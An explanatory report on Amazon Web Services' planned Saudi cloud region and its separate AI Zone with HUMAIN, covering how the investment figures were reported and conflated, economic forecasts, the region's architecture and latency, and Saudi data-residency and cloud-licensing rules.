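# AWS in Saudi Arabia: the $5.3 billion cloud region and the 50-megawatt AI Zone with HUMAIN

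## What AWS announced, and the terms needed to read it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has two projects under way in Saudi Arabia. One is a cloud region, a group of data centres that AWS is building for its ordinary cloud services. The other is the AI Zone, a Riyadh facility for AI chips that AWS is planning with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company. On 31 August 2026, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, Amazon said that the region was "on track to launch in December 2026", and that AWS and HUMAIN would make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available in the AI Zone by 2028.

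The $5.3 billion in many headlines is for the cloud region. The AI Zone has a separate joint plan of more than $5 billion. Amazon's August text mentioned both projects but gave only the first figure, which probably explains why some of the coverage combined them. Chain Store Age's *Amazon investing $5.3B in Saudi Arabia cloud, AI infrastructure* (2026) joined the two in its headline, although the article tied the money to the region. Mboizi's *AWS Targets December Launch for Saudi Arabia Cloud Region* (2026) kept them separate.

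Reports also differ on the day of the announcement. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade news site, gave 5 September, which is too late. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), published on 1 September, gave Monday, 31 August. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (2026) also posted nearly the same text as Amazon's on 1 September. Combs (2026) reported the news of the AWS region on 31 August in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*.

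### The companies

AWS has sold computing over the internet since 2006. Its customers rent processing power, storage and software as they need them, and AWS owns and runs the machines. By August 2026 it had 39 regions around the world. The Saudi region would be its first in the kingdom, where two other large foreign providers, Google and Oracle, already run regions.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN in May 2025, according to PPC Land, and NVIDIA (2025), the American chip company, announced a partnership with it the same month. Tareq Amin is HUMAIN's chief executive. The company builds data centres, sells computing capacity, and develops AI models and software. Its best-known model is ALLAM, a large language model (a system that interprets and produces text) built primarily for Arabic.

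The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns HUMAIN and invests money on behalf of the state. HUMAIN therefore serves government policy as well as being a business, and its ability to pay for data centres depends partly on PIF. That policy is Vision 2030, the government's programme for making the economy less dependent on oil. Amazon has linked both the region and the AI Zone to Vision 2030.

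### Regions, zones, chips and megawatts

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one geographic area where a customer can choose to store its data and run its programs. A Saudi hospital that wants to keep its patient records in the country could store them in the Saudi region. The choice also affects speed, because a request from Riyadh travels a shorter distance to a data centre inside the kingdom than to one in Europe.

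AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* defines an availability zone as one or more data centres with backup power and network connections, and sets a minimum of three zones per region. AWS plans three for Saudi Arabia at launch. Each zone has its own power supply, cooling and physical security. The zones are many kilometres apart, so that a power cut or flood at one should not affect the next, but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that a customer's program can write the same data in two of them at almost the same time.

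"AI Zone" is the name AWS and HUMAIN gave to one planned facility. It is not an availability zone, a technical term for which AWS sets fixed requirements. The terms are even easier to confuse in Arabic, which uses the same word, *mintaqa*, for the cloud region, each availability zone and the AI Zone.

The AI Zone's accelerators set it apart. These chips are built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and they do many of these calculations at once. The AI Zone is to have both Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most familiar kind of accelerator, and Trainium, Amazon's own design.

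Customers would use these chips for training and inference. Training creates an AI model by processing huge numbers of examples and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. A large training job can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. It consists of many small jobs that continue for as long as people use the model.

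A megawatt is a million watts. The data centre industry measures a site's size by how many megawatts it can supply at any one moment, because electricity is usually what limits how many chips a building can run. The figure can count only the power for the computers, which engineers call the IT load, or the power for the whole site, including cooling and other equipment. If cooling and other overheads draw a quarter as much power as the computers do, a site with 50 megawatts in total has only 40 for the computers. Amazon did not specify which measure its 50 megawatts refers to.

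### The statements from March 2024 to August 2026

AWS first announced the region in March 2024. Amazon's *AWS to launch an infrastructure Region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described a 2026 launch, three availability zones, and a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion in the kingdom. It also discussed training programmes and two "innovation centers" for start-ups at length. It did not mention an AI Zone, and HUMAIN did not yet exist.

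The AI Zone announcement followed on 13 May 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN, AWS launch $5 billion AI Zone in Saudi Arabia* (2025). AWS and HUMAIN said they would jointly invest more than $5 billion, which Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* called "an additional investment" on top of the region. No later statement separates the two projects so plainly. AWS also said it was already building the region. The companies listed types of equipment and services for the AI Zone but gave no chip count, power capacity or opening date.

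AWS and HUMAIN gave a number for the chips at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, the date on Converge Digest's *AWS and HUMAIN Plan Riyadh “AI Zone” with Up to 150,000 Accelerators* (2025). They planned to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh, including Nvidia's GB300 systems and Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS also became HUMAIN's "preferred AI partner". In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), Amin described the AI Zone as the start of "a multi-gigawatt journey" (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). There was still no date for the chips, and the release ended with HUMAIN's standard warning that actual results might differ materially from its expectations.

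In the fourth statement, on 4 May 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced that HUMAIN ONE, its system for building and supervising AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction), would run on AWS. Customers would be able to buy it through AWS Marketplace, AWS's online catalogue of other companies' software. Campaign Middle East's *HUMAIN unveils HUMAIN ONE* had already covered the product's launch at the ninth Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh. HUMAIN called the Saudi region "upcoming" and repeated the joint plan of more than $5 billion, but gave no new details about the AI Zone's size or timing.

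### New and old promises in the August statement

Much of what AWS said at LEAP had appeared before. The table sets the main items of the August statement against the earlier ones.

| August 2026 | Earlier statements | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Region to open in December 2026 | "2026" (March 2024 and May 2025) | AWS named the month |
| More than $5.3 billion for the region | Same sum (March 2024) | Nothing |
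| Up to 50 MW in the AI Zone by 2028 | Up to 150,000 accelerators, undated (November 2025) | First power figure and first date |
| Trainium and "the latest" Nvidia hardware | Trainium and Nvidia GB300 (November 2025) | AWS no longer named the Nvidia model |
| ALLAM "soon" on Amazon Bedrock | Joint work on Arabic models (May and November 2025) | A sales channel for ALLAM |
| HUMAIN Fabric on AWS Marketplace | HUMAIN ONE, with Fabric as a component, on Marketplace (May 2026) | AWS named Fabric separately |
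| Agreements with stc Group and ZainTECH | stc already an AWS customer (March 2024) | New agreements |
| Training for 100,000 Saudis and 10,000 women | Same targets (May 2025) | Nothing |
| Two innovation centres | Same (March 2024) | Nothing |

Amazon Bedrock, in the fifth row, is an AWS service that lets customers use AI models from several companies without managing the chips underneath. HUMAIN Fabric is software for collecting and governing a company's data. stc Group is a large Saudi telecommunications company, and ZainTECH helps organisations in the region adopt digital services.

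The substantial additions are the month and the 50 megawatts. AWS had promised a 2026 opening from the beginning and has now narrowed that to December, so a delay of even a few weeks would push the opening past 2026.

The AI Zone figure is loosely worded. "Up to" sets a ceiling, so a facility with 20 megawatts in 2028 would not contradict it. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. Fifty megawatts is one twentieth of a gigawatt, a modest first step on the multi-gigawatt journey Amin had spoken of nine months earlier.

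Amazon's August text also gave no accelerator count, but this omission does not amount to a withdrawal of the figure. Two days after the announcement, the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية published *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر* (2026), based on an interview with Madhavi Reddy, who runs AWS in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. The article gave the 50 megawatts and the 150,000 accelerators as parts of one plan, which does not establish that 50 megawatts could power that many chips.

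In May 2025, Amazon credited the consultancy PwC with the estimate that AI would add $130 billion to the Saudi economy by 2030. In August 2026, Amazon gave the same amount and year but credited a report that AWS had commissioned from IDC, a market research firm. Both firms may have reached the same figure. Either way, it is a forecast for AI across the whole Saudi economy and doesn't measure what the region or the AI Zone would contribute.

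### Whether the region has opened

As of 6 December 2026, there was no report that the Saudi region had opened. The latest dated check is from 28 November, in آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), an Arabic-language survey of cloud regions by a software company (Ifynx in English) with clients in the kingdom. It listed the AWS region as on schedule for December but relied on the August announcement, so it is not independent evidence of progress. It also cited an AWS partner company's statement of 5 November that the region's code was still unpublished. The code is the short identifier, such as me-south-1 for the AWS region in Bahrain, that customers enter in their software to choose where it runs.

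AWS's own pages are older but consistent with this. In mid-August they listed 39 regions and 123 availability zones in operation, with Saudi Arabia and Chile the only other regions announced. Amazon said the Saudi launch would bring the total to 40, which suggests it expected to open there before Chile.

None of this points to a delay, since AWS gave only a month, December, and most of it remained. But Microsoft's experience is a reason for some caution about launch dates announced at the same conference. On LEAP's opening day, Microsoft promised customers a Saudi region in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). آيفينيكس found that Microsoft's public list still showed the region as "coming soon" on 28 November. آيفينيكس did not conclude that the region was late, because providers often update such lists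 only on the day a region opens. But it advised customers not to schedule their own launches around the region until Microsoft confirmed general availability, and the same caution makes sense for anyone waiting on AWS.

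## What the $5.3 billion pays for

The $5.3 billion is Amazon's own planned spending on the Saudi cloud region, and nearly all of it will probably go on data centres and the equipment inside them. Amazon has not published a breakdown, so the best guide is how it described the money on three occasions.

In March 2024, Amazon said AWS was "planning to invest" more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, including training for students and software developers. By May 2025, Amazon said it was "investing" the $5.3 billion specifically "to develop this new region". In August 2026, it called the sum "planned cloud infrastructure investment" and described its training programmes as "beyond infrastructure". The sum therefore included training in 2024 and apparently excluded it in 2026, although the amount stayed the same. The figure in riyals, 19.88 billion, is a conversion at the fixed exchange rate of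 3.75 to the dollar.

The change probably matters little, since the training is likely to be cheap. In the March 2024 release, Amazon put the cost of its worldwide programme of free cloud training at "hundreds of millions of dollars" for 29 million people, or at most about $34 a person. At that rate, training 100,000 Saudis would cost $3.4 million. Classroom teaching costs more than online courses, but even at ten times the price, the bill would be less than 1% of $5.3 billion. The two innovation centres and some research grants have no published price, but they are unlikely to add much to the total.

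The rest is infrastructure, which could mean land, buildings, power and cooling systems, network cables and servers. Amazon has not said how much goes to each, or whether the $5.3 billion also covers growth after the region opens. AWS can add servers to a region for years as customers arrive, so the data centres that open in December may have cost much less than the full amount.

### How the two sums became one

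The AI Zone's $5 billion-plus is separate from the $5.3 billion for the cloud region, but the two figures are close enough to confuse. PPC Land, for example, mistakenly assigned the $5.3 billion to the 50-megawatt AI Zone in its headline, although the article correctly traced the money to the region announced in March 2024. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology tied the $5.3 billion to the region and described the HUMAIN partnership in a separate sentence.

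AWS's regional manager, Madhavi Reddy, separated the two investments most clearly in the September 2026 interview with الاقتصادية. The newspaper reported $5.3 billion for the region and more than $5 billion for the AI Zone, for a total of more than $10.3 billion. That total counts the AI Zone separately from the $5.3 billion. Structure Research's *AWS building new cloud infrastructure region and dedicated AI Zone* had also added the two amounts in July 2025, rounding the total to "over $10b".

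HUMAIN is to pay part of the AI Zone money, and some of that money is for services and training, which are not usually capital investment, so الاقتصادية went too far in describing the whole $10.3 billion as AWS's capital investment in the kingdom. If both plans go ahead in full, AWS's own contribution could be anywhere from a little over $5.3 billion to nearly all of the $10.3 billion.

An older $10 billion figure also circulates. When AWS announced the region in March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a Saudi government statement that several firms, including AWS, would invest more than $10 billion in data centres. AWS's share was the same $5.3 billion. The AI Zone did not yet exist, so the similarity to Reddy's total is a coincidence.

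| Sum | What it covers | Who is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5.3 billion | The cloud region | Amazon |
| More than $5 billion | AI Zone plan: infrastructure, AWS services and training | AWS and HUMAIN, in unstated shares |
| More than $10.3 billion | Both of these plans | AWS and HUMAIN |
| More than $10 billion (March 2024) | Data centre plans of several firms, including the AWS region | AWS and other companies |

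### How firm the money is

Some coverage also made the plan sound more binding than it is. Duprey (2026), in *Amazon's $5.3 Billion Saudi Arabia Bet Is Turning Heads on Wall Street*, wrote that AWS had "just committed a staggering sum" and called it a "multi-year capital commitment". Amazon had described the spending as "planned", and the plan was more than two years old. A company can shrink, delay or drop a plan it has announced, but once it signs a contract it generally has to pay what it agreed or pay to get out.

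Amazon lists its contractual commitments in its annual and quarterly reports to investors. edgar.tools' *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES* reproduces the note from the 2025 annual report, which shows $439.7 billion of commitments at the end of that year. The note breaks them down by type and by the year payment is due, but not by country, and it doesn't mention Saudi Arabia or HUMAIN.

Amazon could still have binding Saudi contracts. A leased building in Riyadh could easily be part of the $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and an order for servers could be part of the $84.8 billion of purchases that Amazon cannot back out of, which include energy and equipment. The note also leaves out ordinary purchase orders that Amazon can generally cancel. Even if the whole $5.3 billion were under contract, it would be only 1.2% of the total, and Amazon would have little reason to list it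 separately.

The $578 billion in EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) is money that customers have promised to pay Amazon, mostly for AWS services, not money that Amazon has promised to spend.

Construction is better evidence of spending on the region than the accounts are. AWS said in May 2025 that it was already building, and it cannot open three availability zones in December without having paid for or leased many of the buildings and machines. Much of the launch cost is therefore probably spent or owed by now, but the amount is unknown because Amazon has not published a spending schedule or a running total. Opening on time would not prove that Amazon had spent $5.3 billion, since the sum has no end date.

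The figure has also not changed in 29 months, which is a little odd. Amazon's spending plans elsewhere grew sharply over that period, and companies normally revise a working budget for a large construction project. The $5.3 billion looks more like a public pledge that Amazon set at the start and has repeated since.

The AI Zone money is much less firm. Amazon said in May 2025 that the two companies had "plans to invest", but did not give each company's share, a schedule or an end date. Six months later they still called it a "joint plan", according to the release in Semicon Leaders Asia's *AWS and HUMAIN Partner to Deploy 150,000 AI Accelerators*. By then they had a target for the number of chips, but the sum had not changed.

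What counts towards the $5 billion is also unclear. Both releases list AI infrastructure, AWS services, and training and "talent development". The companies have not said whether HUMAIN's payments for AWS services count. If they do, part of the "investment" is revenue for Amazon. The training may overlap with training for the region, since Amazon described its Amazon Academy courses in both the March 2024 and May 2025 releases without saying which sum would pay for them.

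Amazon also has not said that the $5 billion pays for the 50 megawatts. It announced the $5 billion 15 months before the 50-megawatt figure, and in August 2026 it gave no dollar amount for the AI Zone. الاقتصادية put the two figures in one sentence. It is reasonable to read them as linked, but that would mean a high price of about $100 million per megawatt, and the $5 billion could equally have been meant for a larger site or a longer period.

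### The Saudi sum beside Amazon's other spending

Amazon can almost certainly afford the region. Its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026, the company said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October.

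The $220 billion covers the whole company, including robots and satellites, but AWS gets most of it. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October call with investors, put capital spending in the third quarter alone at $75.9 billion, about 14 times the $5.3 billion for Saudi Arabia.

At the 2026 rate, Amazon spends $5.3 billion in about nine days. If it had spread the Saudi spending evenly from the announcement in March 2024 to December 2026, the cost would be about $1.9 billion a year, or less than 1% of the 2026 budget. The actual spending was surely less even, with much of the cost of servers likely to fall near the opening. Duprey found that the announcement "did not drive a distinct move" in Amazon's share price, despite the headline about Wall Street.

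Amazon has pledged much more to other places. PPC Land reported a $48 billion package for India through 2030, about nine times the Saudi figure. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced $12 billion of data centres in Louisiana in February 2026 and another $6 billion later that year, together more than three times the Saudi figure. These are also announced sums, and they may not cover the same kinds of spending. The Indian pledge at least has an end year, so it can be checked.

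Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after it pays for property and equipment, was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. It attributed the drop mainly to investment in AI. If investors lost patience and Amazon had to cut spending, the Saudi projects would be among many candidates, although cancelling a nearly finished region would save little. Amazon showed no sign of a general cutback in October, when it said it expected capital spending to rise significantly in 2027.

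For the AI Zone, a shortage of equipment seems a more realistic problem than a shortage of money. D'Innocenzio reported that Jassy told investors Amazon was installing an AI chip roughly every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". According to EconoTimes, Jassy also said AWS had already sold a sizable share of its 2028 capacity. With demand that high, Amazon can use its chips almost anywhere, so Riyadh has to compete with sites that may be easier to supply and run. Whether HUMAIN can pay its share is a separate question, because it relies partly on borrowing.

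### The economic forecasts

Amazon has promoted the projects with forecasts that AI will add $130 billion to the Saudi economy by 2030 and that cloud computing could generate $191 billion of economic value by 2033. Neither forecast supports treating these sums as the return on the $5.3 billion.

Amazon has not explained why it changed the source of the $130 billion figure from PwC to IDC, or how both firms arrived at the same number. In the May 2025 release, the PwC figure was the Saudi share, just over 40%, of an estimated $320 billion for the whole Middle East. AWS paid for the IDC report, so PPC Land reasonably called its figure a "vendor-sponsored projection". The report could still be sound, but AWS has an interest in a large estimate, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the assumptions.

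Amazon quoted the result in both cases without the method. Economists making such forecasts typically assume how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much more each worker will then produce, and compare the outcome with an imagined economy that has less AI or none. Small changes to either assumption can move the result by tens of billions of dollars, and so can the choice of comparison. An economist who assumes that Saudi firms would otherwise have made no technical progress will get a much bigger number than one who assumes they would have improved in other ways.

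It is also unclear whether IDC's $130 billion figure covers one year or several. الاقتصادية described it as a contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, which suggests $130 billion of extra output in 2030. But "by 2030" could also mean a running total, and $130 billion spread over five years would be $26 billion a year.

The origin of the $191 billion estimate is less certain. Reddy gave the figure to الاقتصادية, which attributed it to an unnamed "independent study". This may be a 2023 report by Telecom Advisory Services, a consultancy, which Amazon cited in May 2025 for a forecast that public cloud services would unlock $733 billion across the Middle East and North Africa by 2033. Both estimates cover the same subject and end in the same year, and $191 billion is 26% of the regional total, a plausible Saudi share. But the match is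 a guess, and the study's independence is hard to assess without knowing who wrote it and who paid for it.

"Economic value" is also a looser term than GDP, since it can include savings to businesses and benefits to consumers that GDP doesn't count. Adding the $191 billion to the $130 billion could count some of the same value twice, because businesses run much of their AI on cloud services. A hospital that used AWS to run an AI model, for example, could appear in both forecasts.

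Both numbers include what customers buy from Google, Oracle and every other supplier, so neither measures what AWS's projects alone will add. To isolate the region's effect, an economist would have to estimate what Saudi customers would have done without it. Some would have used a competitor's data centres in the kingdom. Others would have kept using AWS data centres abroad. Almosafer and stc Group, for example, were already AWS customers in March 2024, before there was a Saudi region. These customers gain only the advantage of a local data centre over a foreign one. That may be valuable, especially where rules require data to stay in the country, but it is far smaller than the whole value of using the cloud.

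The same problem affects Reddy's claim, also in الاقتصادية, that moving to the cloud can cut a business's operating costs by 50 to 80%. That figure applies to organisations that give up their own older systems, and a company that already rents computing from AWS in another country has made most of that saving.

The construction money will bring Saudi Arabia some income, though less than $5.3 billion. GDP counts what a country produces, so imports do not add to it. If AWS buys a server made abroad and ships it to Riyadh, the purchase raises investment and imports by the same amount and leaves Saudi GDP unchanged. Local builders' wages and payments to Saudi contractors do count. Amazon has not said how much of the $5.3 billion it will spend with Saudi suppliers, and its three main announcements include no estimate of how many jobs the region or the AI Zone would create.

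## How the Saudi cloud region works

The Saudi region's three availability zones can hold up-to-date copies of the same records, but customers often have to set up their programs to use more than one zone. For hospitals, banks and government bodies, where their data is legally located will often matter more than faster responses from a nearby data centre.

### From a doctor's request to the stored copies

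A private hospital in Riyadh, for example, might keep its patient records in the region. When a doctor there saves a blood test result, the request travels over an encrypted connection to a load balancer, a service that distributes incoming requests among the hospital's rented servers. One server checks that the doctor is allowed to change the record, then sends the result to the database.

With the "Multi-AZ" option of Amazon's database service, the hospital has a main database in one availability zone and a standby in another. The main database sends the new result to the standby and confirms the change only after the standby has stored it, so both zones hold the result by the time the doctor's screen shows "saved". The wait is short because light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A round trip between zones 100 kilometres apart takes about one millisecond, plus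 some delay in the equipment.

If the main zone loses power, AWS switches the hospital to the standby, usually within a minute or two. Doctors may have to re-enter whatever they were typing, but they keep every result the database had confirmed.

Other services copy data differently. S3, Amazon's file storage service, keeps each X-ray or scan in at least three zones under its standard setting, while the virtual disks that AWS attaches to rented servers are copied within only one zone. If a hospital ran its own database on one such disk, the database would go offline if that zone failed, even though the region had two others. This is why Amazon said in March 2024 that customers "can design their applications to run in multiple Availability Zones".

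Copies in several zones don't protect against mistakes either. When a clerk deletes the wrong record, the standby deletes it too, so the hospital also needs backups of older versions. A large enough event can also disable several zones at once, as Iranian strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf did in 2026.

If the doctor then asks for a summary of the patient's last five visits, the hospital's program fetches the notes from the database, adds an instruction and sends the text to Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock passes it to a language model running on accelerators, and the model produces the summary. The program shows the summary to the doctor and can save it in the database, with a copy in the second zone as before.

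Bedrock's cross-region inference feature, which Mboizi mentions as part of AWS's regional expansion, can send a request to a data centre in another region, for instance when the customer's own region has no spare capacity for the model. Files the hospital stores in Saudi Arabia stay there, but the visit notes in the request and the summary that comes back may leave the country each time a doctor uses the AI feature.

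### Which AI services will be there at launch

In August 2026, Amazon said the region would provide "access to leading AI services like Amazon Bedrock", but it did not list the models or other services that would be available at launch. "Access" could mean that models run on chips in the region, or that Saudi customers reach models elsewhere through cross-region inference.

The longer list of AI services in the May 2025 announcement doesn't settle this, because Amazon was describing the AI Zone. Amazon named Bedrock, SageMaker (a service for building and training models) and Amazon Q (an AI assistant for businesses). Its August statement also did not list the regions where ALLAM would run on Bedrock. AWS has not explained whether Bedrock in the Saudi region will rely on the AI Zone's chips, some of which may not arrive until 2028.

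New AWS regions usually open with the basic services, such as servers, storage and databases, and gain others over the following months and years. Mboizi therefore advised customers to check which services are available locally when the region opens. The hospital needs to know whether the particular model it wants will run inside the kingdom, and whether it can switch off routing to other regions.

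### How much time a local region saves

In 2024, Amazon promised "even lower latency", the delay between sending a request and getting a response, but gave no figures. Distance sets a minimum latency, which is easy to estimate from the speed of light in fibre.

| Data centre location | Rough distance from central Riyadh | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh area | 50 km | 0.5 milliseconds |
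| Bahrain | 420 km | 4 milliseconds |
| Dubai | 870 km | 9 milliseconds |
| Mumbai | 2,800 km | 28 milliseconds |
| Frankfurt | 4,300 km | 43 milliseconds |

These estimates assume a straight cable. Real cables follow coasts and roads, and network equipment adds delay, so actual times can easily be twice as long. AWS has regions in all four countries outside Saudi Arabia, but the strikes make Bahrain and the UAE less dependable. Customers who have moved their programs from the Gulf to Mumbai or Frankfurt have the most to gain.

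The table also assumes that the Saudi region is near Riyadh, but Amazon did not name a city in its two main announcements of the region. Jeddah is about 850 kilometres from Riyadh, so a region in Jeddah would be no faster for a Riyadh hospital than one in Dubai.

How much of this a user notices depends on the program. If software at the hospital makes 50 database requests one after another to build a page, the waiting over the shortest possible path adds up to more than two seconds with Frankfurt and about 0.025 seconds with a site in Riyadh. But a well-designed cloud program runs next to its database, so only a few messages travel the long distance. A model may take several seconds to write the doctor's summary, so saving a tenth of a second is barely noticeable. Voice calls, online games and card payments benefit more.

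### Which data must stay in the kingdom

Saudi Arabia's strictest rules on keeping data in the country apply to state bodies, banks and the operators of critical infrastructure. Other companies can send personal data abroad if they meet certain conditions.

Those conditions come from the Personal Data Protection Law, which covers information that can identify a person. The law also applies to organisations abroad that handle data about people living in Saudi Arabia. The original 2021 version came close to banning transfers out of the country, but the government loosened it in 2023, before it took effect. *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) contains the detailed rules, and a separate regulation covers transfers. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which enforces the law, amended the transfer regulation in 2024.

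An organisation may send personal data abroad only for a purpose that the law accepts, such as carrying out a contract with the person concerned. It may send only the data that the purpose requires, and the transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests. The destination should protect the data about as well as Saudi law does. If SDAIA has not recognised the destination as adequate, the organisation can generally use other safeguards, such as SDAIA's standard contract clauses.

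Health data counts as sensitive under the law, so a private hospital that regularly sent patient records to Frankfurt would have to assess the risks first and meet the other conditions. Breaking the law can bring a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), doubled for a repeat offence. The hospital could avoid transferring data abroad by using the Saudi region, as long as the model and the backups were local too. It would still have to secure the data and report serious leaks to SDAIA within 72 hours.

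State data comes under a separate system. Government bodies sort their data into four levels according to the harm that a leak could do:

- Public data would do no harm.
- Confidential data, which some official English texts call "restricted", could do limited harm to a public body or a person.
- Secret data could seriously damage national interests.
- Top Secret data could do exceptional damage that would be very hard to repair.

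The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates cloud computing, uses these levels to decide which providers may hold which data. The table follows CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*.

| CST category | Private customers | State data |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | Individuals and businesses, except financial firms | None |
| Class A | Individuals, businesses and non-profits | Public |
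| Class B | Individuals, businesses and non-profits | Public and Confidential |
| Class C | Individuals, businesses and non-profits | All four levels |

The private hospital could use a provider in any of the four categories, but a bank could not use one in the Qualifying category. A Ministry of Health hospital would probably need Class B or C, because its patient records are state data and disclosing them would harm patients.

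The categories come from the fourth version of CST's *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations*, which took effect on 10 October 2023. A provider that controls a data centre used for cloud services in the kingdom must register, according to Huawei Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about the Saudi Arabia Class C License*. *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm Al Tamimi, explains that registration is free and lasts three years, and that a provider needs Class C to serve the full range of customers.

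The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) adds technical rules. Its Essential Cybersecurity Controls apply to state bodies and to private operators of critical infrastructure, and its Cloud Cybersecurity Controls apply to cloud providers and their customers. O'Connell wrote in *Saudi Arabia's cloud computing regulatory framework 2.0* that the 2018 version of the Essential Controls contained "a very broad restriction" on cloud services based abroad. The NCA appears to have dropped that general rule when it revised the controls in 2024, but there are still limits on where state data can go. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, also lists rules in the cloud controls and in CST's regulations that require data to be kept in the country.

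Banks also answer to the Saudi Central Bank, whose 2017 Cyber Security Framework says they should in principle use cloud services located in Saudi Arabia and must get the central bank's explicit approval to use any abroad. A local AWS region removes the need for that approval, so a Riyadh bank can gain more from it than a private hospital can.

### Which class AWS has

Amazon did not say in March 2024 or August 2026 which CST class AWS holds or is seeking, but its sales plans suggest Class C. AWS's regional manager told الاقتصادية that the region would support government bodies under Saudi regulatory and security requirements, and the newspaper listed government, finance, health and energy as target sectors. With Class A or B, AWS could serve some government customers but would have to turn down Secret and Top Secret data.

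Class C also requires more than an application. Huawei's cloud business received it after the NCA had assessed the company against both sets of controls, according to Nair in *Huawei Cloud gets Class C License from CST Saudi Arabia*. If the NCA needs to inspect working data centres, AWS may not be able to finish the process until the region is running. The region could then open on time in December but be unable to take the most sensitive state data for some months. CST offers an entry route, the Qualifying category, described in its *Registration Guide in the Qualifying Category for Provision of Cloud Computing Services*, but that would exclude banks and all state data.

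A government body or bank that plans to move to the region should ask AWS for its registration certificate, because the region's opening won't by itself mean that AWS is registered.

### What "sovereign-by-design" means

In August 2026, Amazon described all AWS regions as "sovereign-by-design". Digital sovereignty usually means that a country or organisation controls its own data and the systems that hold it. Amazon uses "sovereign-by-design" for a set of technical controls that it offers in every region, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the Saudi region from the others. Those controls come under the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge, which Amazon made in 2022.

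A customer picks a region, and AWS says it will not move the customer's content elsewhere unless the customer agrees or the law requires it. "Content" means the files, databases and programs that a customer puts on AWS. It does not include some other information AWS holds about the customer, such as billing details, and some account settings are stored on systems that AWS runs worldwide.

AWS also tries to keep its own staff from accessing customers' data. Its newer servers use a design called Nitro, in which separate chips handle storage, networking and security. AWS says Nitro gives employees no way to log in to a customer's running server or read its memory. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would contradict this claim. The review is good evidence about the design, but customers still have to trust that AWS runs every machine as described.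 The claim is also narrower for services such as Bedrock, where AWS runs the software that handles the customer's data.

Encryption keys are the strongest control that customers have. A key is a secret number that makes scrambled data readable again. AWS normally stores keys in tamper-resistant hardware and lets the customer decide who may use them. AWS also offers an external key store, which lets the hospital keep the main key on its own equipment. AWS must then send that equipment a request each time it needs to unlock a file's key, and the hospital can refuse.

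But computers generally have to decrypt data to work on it. When the doctor asks for a summary, the visit notes must be readable in the memory of the machine that runs the model. An external key therefore protects stored files well and lets the hospital cut off access, but data in use depends on AWS's other safeguards.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from the rest of AWS, with its own European legal entities and staff who live in the European Union. Amazon's announcements describe no comparable separation for the Saudi region. A Saudi ministry using the region will still depend on a foreign company, so the region is not "sovereign" in that sense.

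### Who could order AWS to hand over data

Because AWS is American, US courts can order it to produce data that it stores in Saudi Arabia. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018 explicitly requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Microsoft had refused to give US investigators emails that it kept in Ireland, arguing that a US warrant did not reach them, and Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

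US investigators still generally need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's files, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. The act sets out a specific procedure for this, but only for countries that have signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Saudi Arabia has not, so AWS would have to ask the court to weigh Saudi law under older and less predictable principles.

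AWS replies that the problem is much smaller in practice than critics suggest. It says it challenges orders that are too broad or conflict with local law, and tries to send investigators to the customer first. It has also reported that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It adds that the act covers foreign cloud companies that do business in the United States, so buying from a non-American provider may not avoid it.

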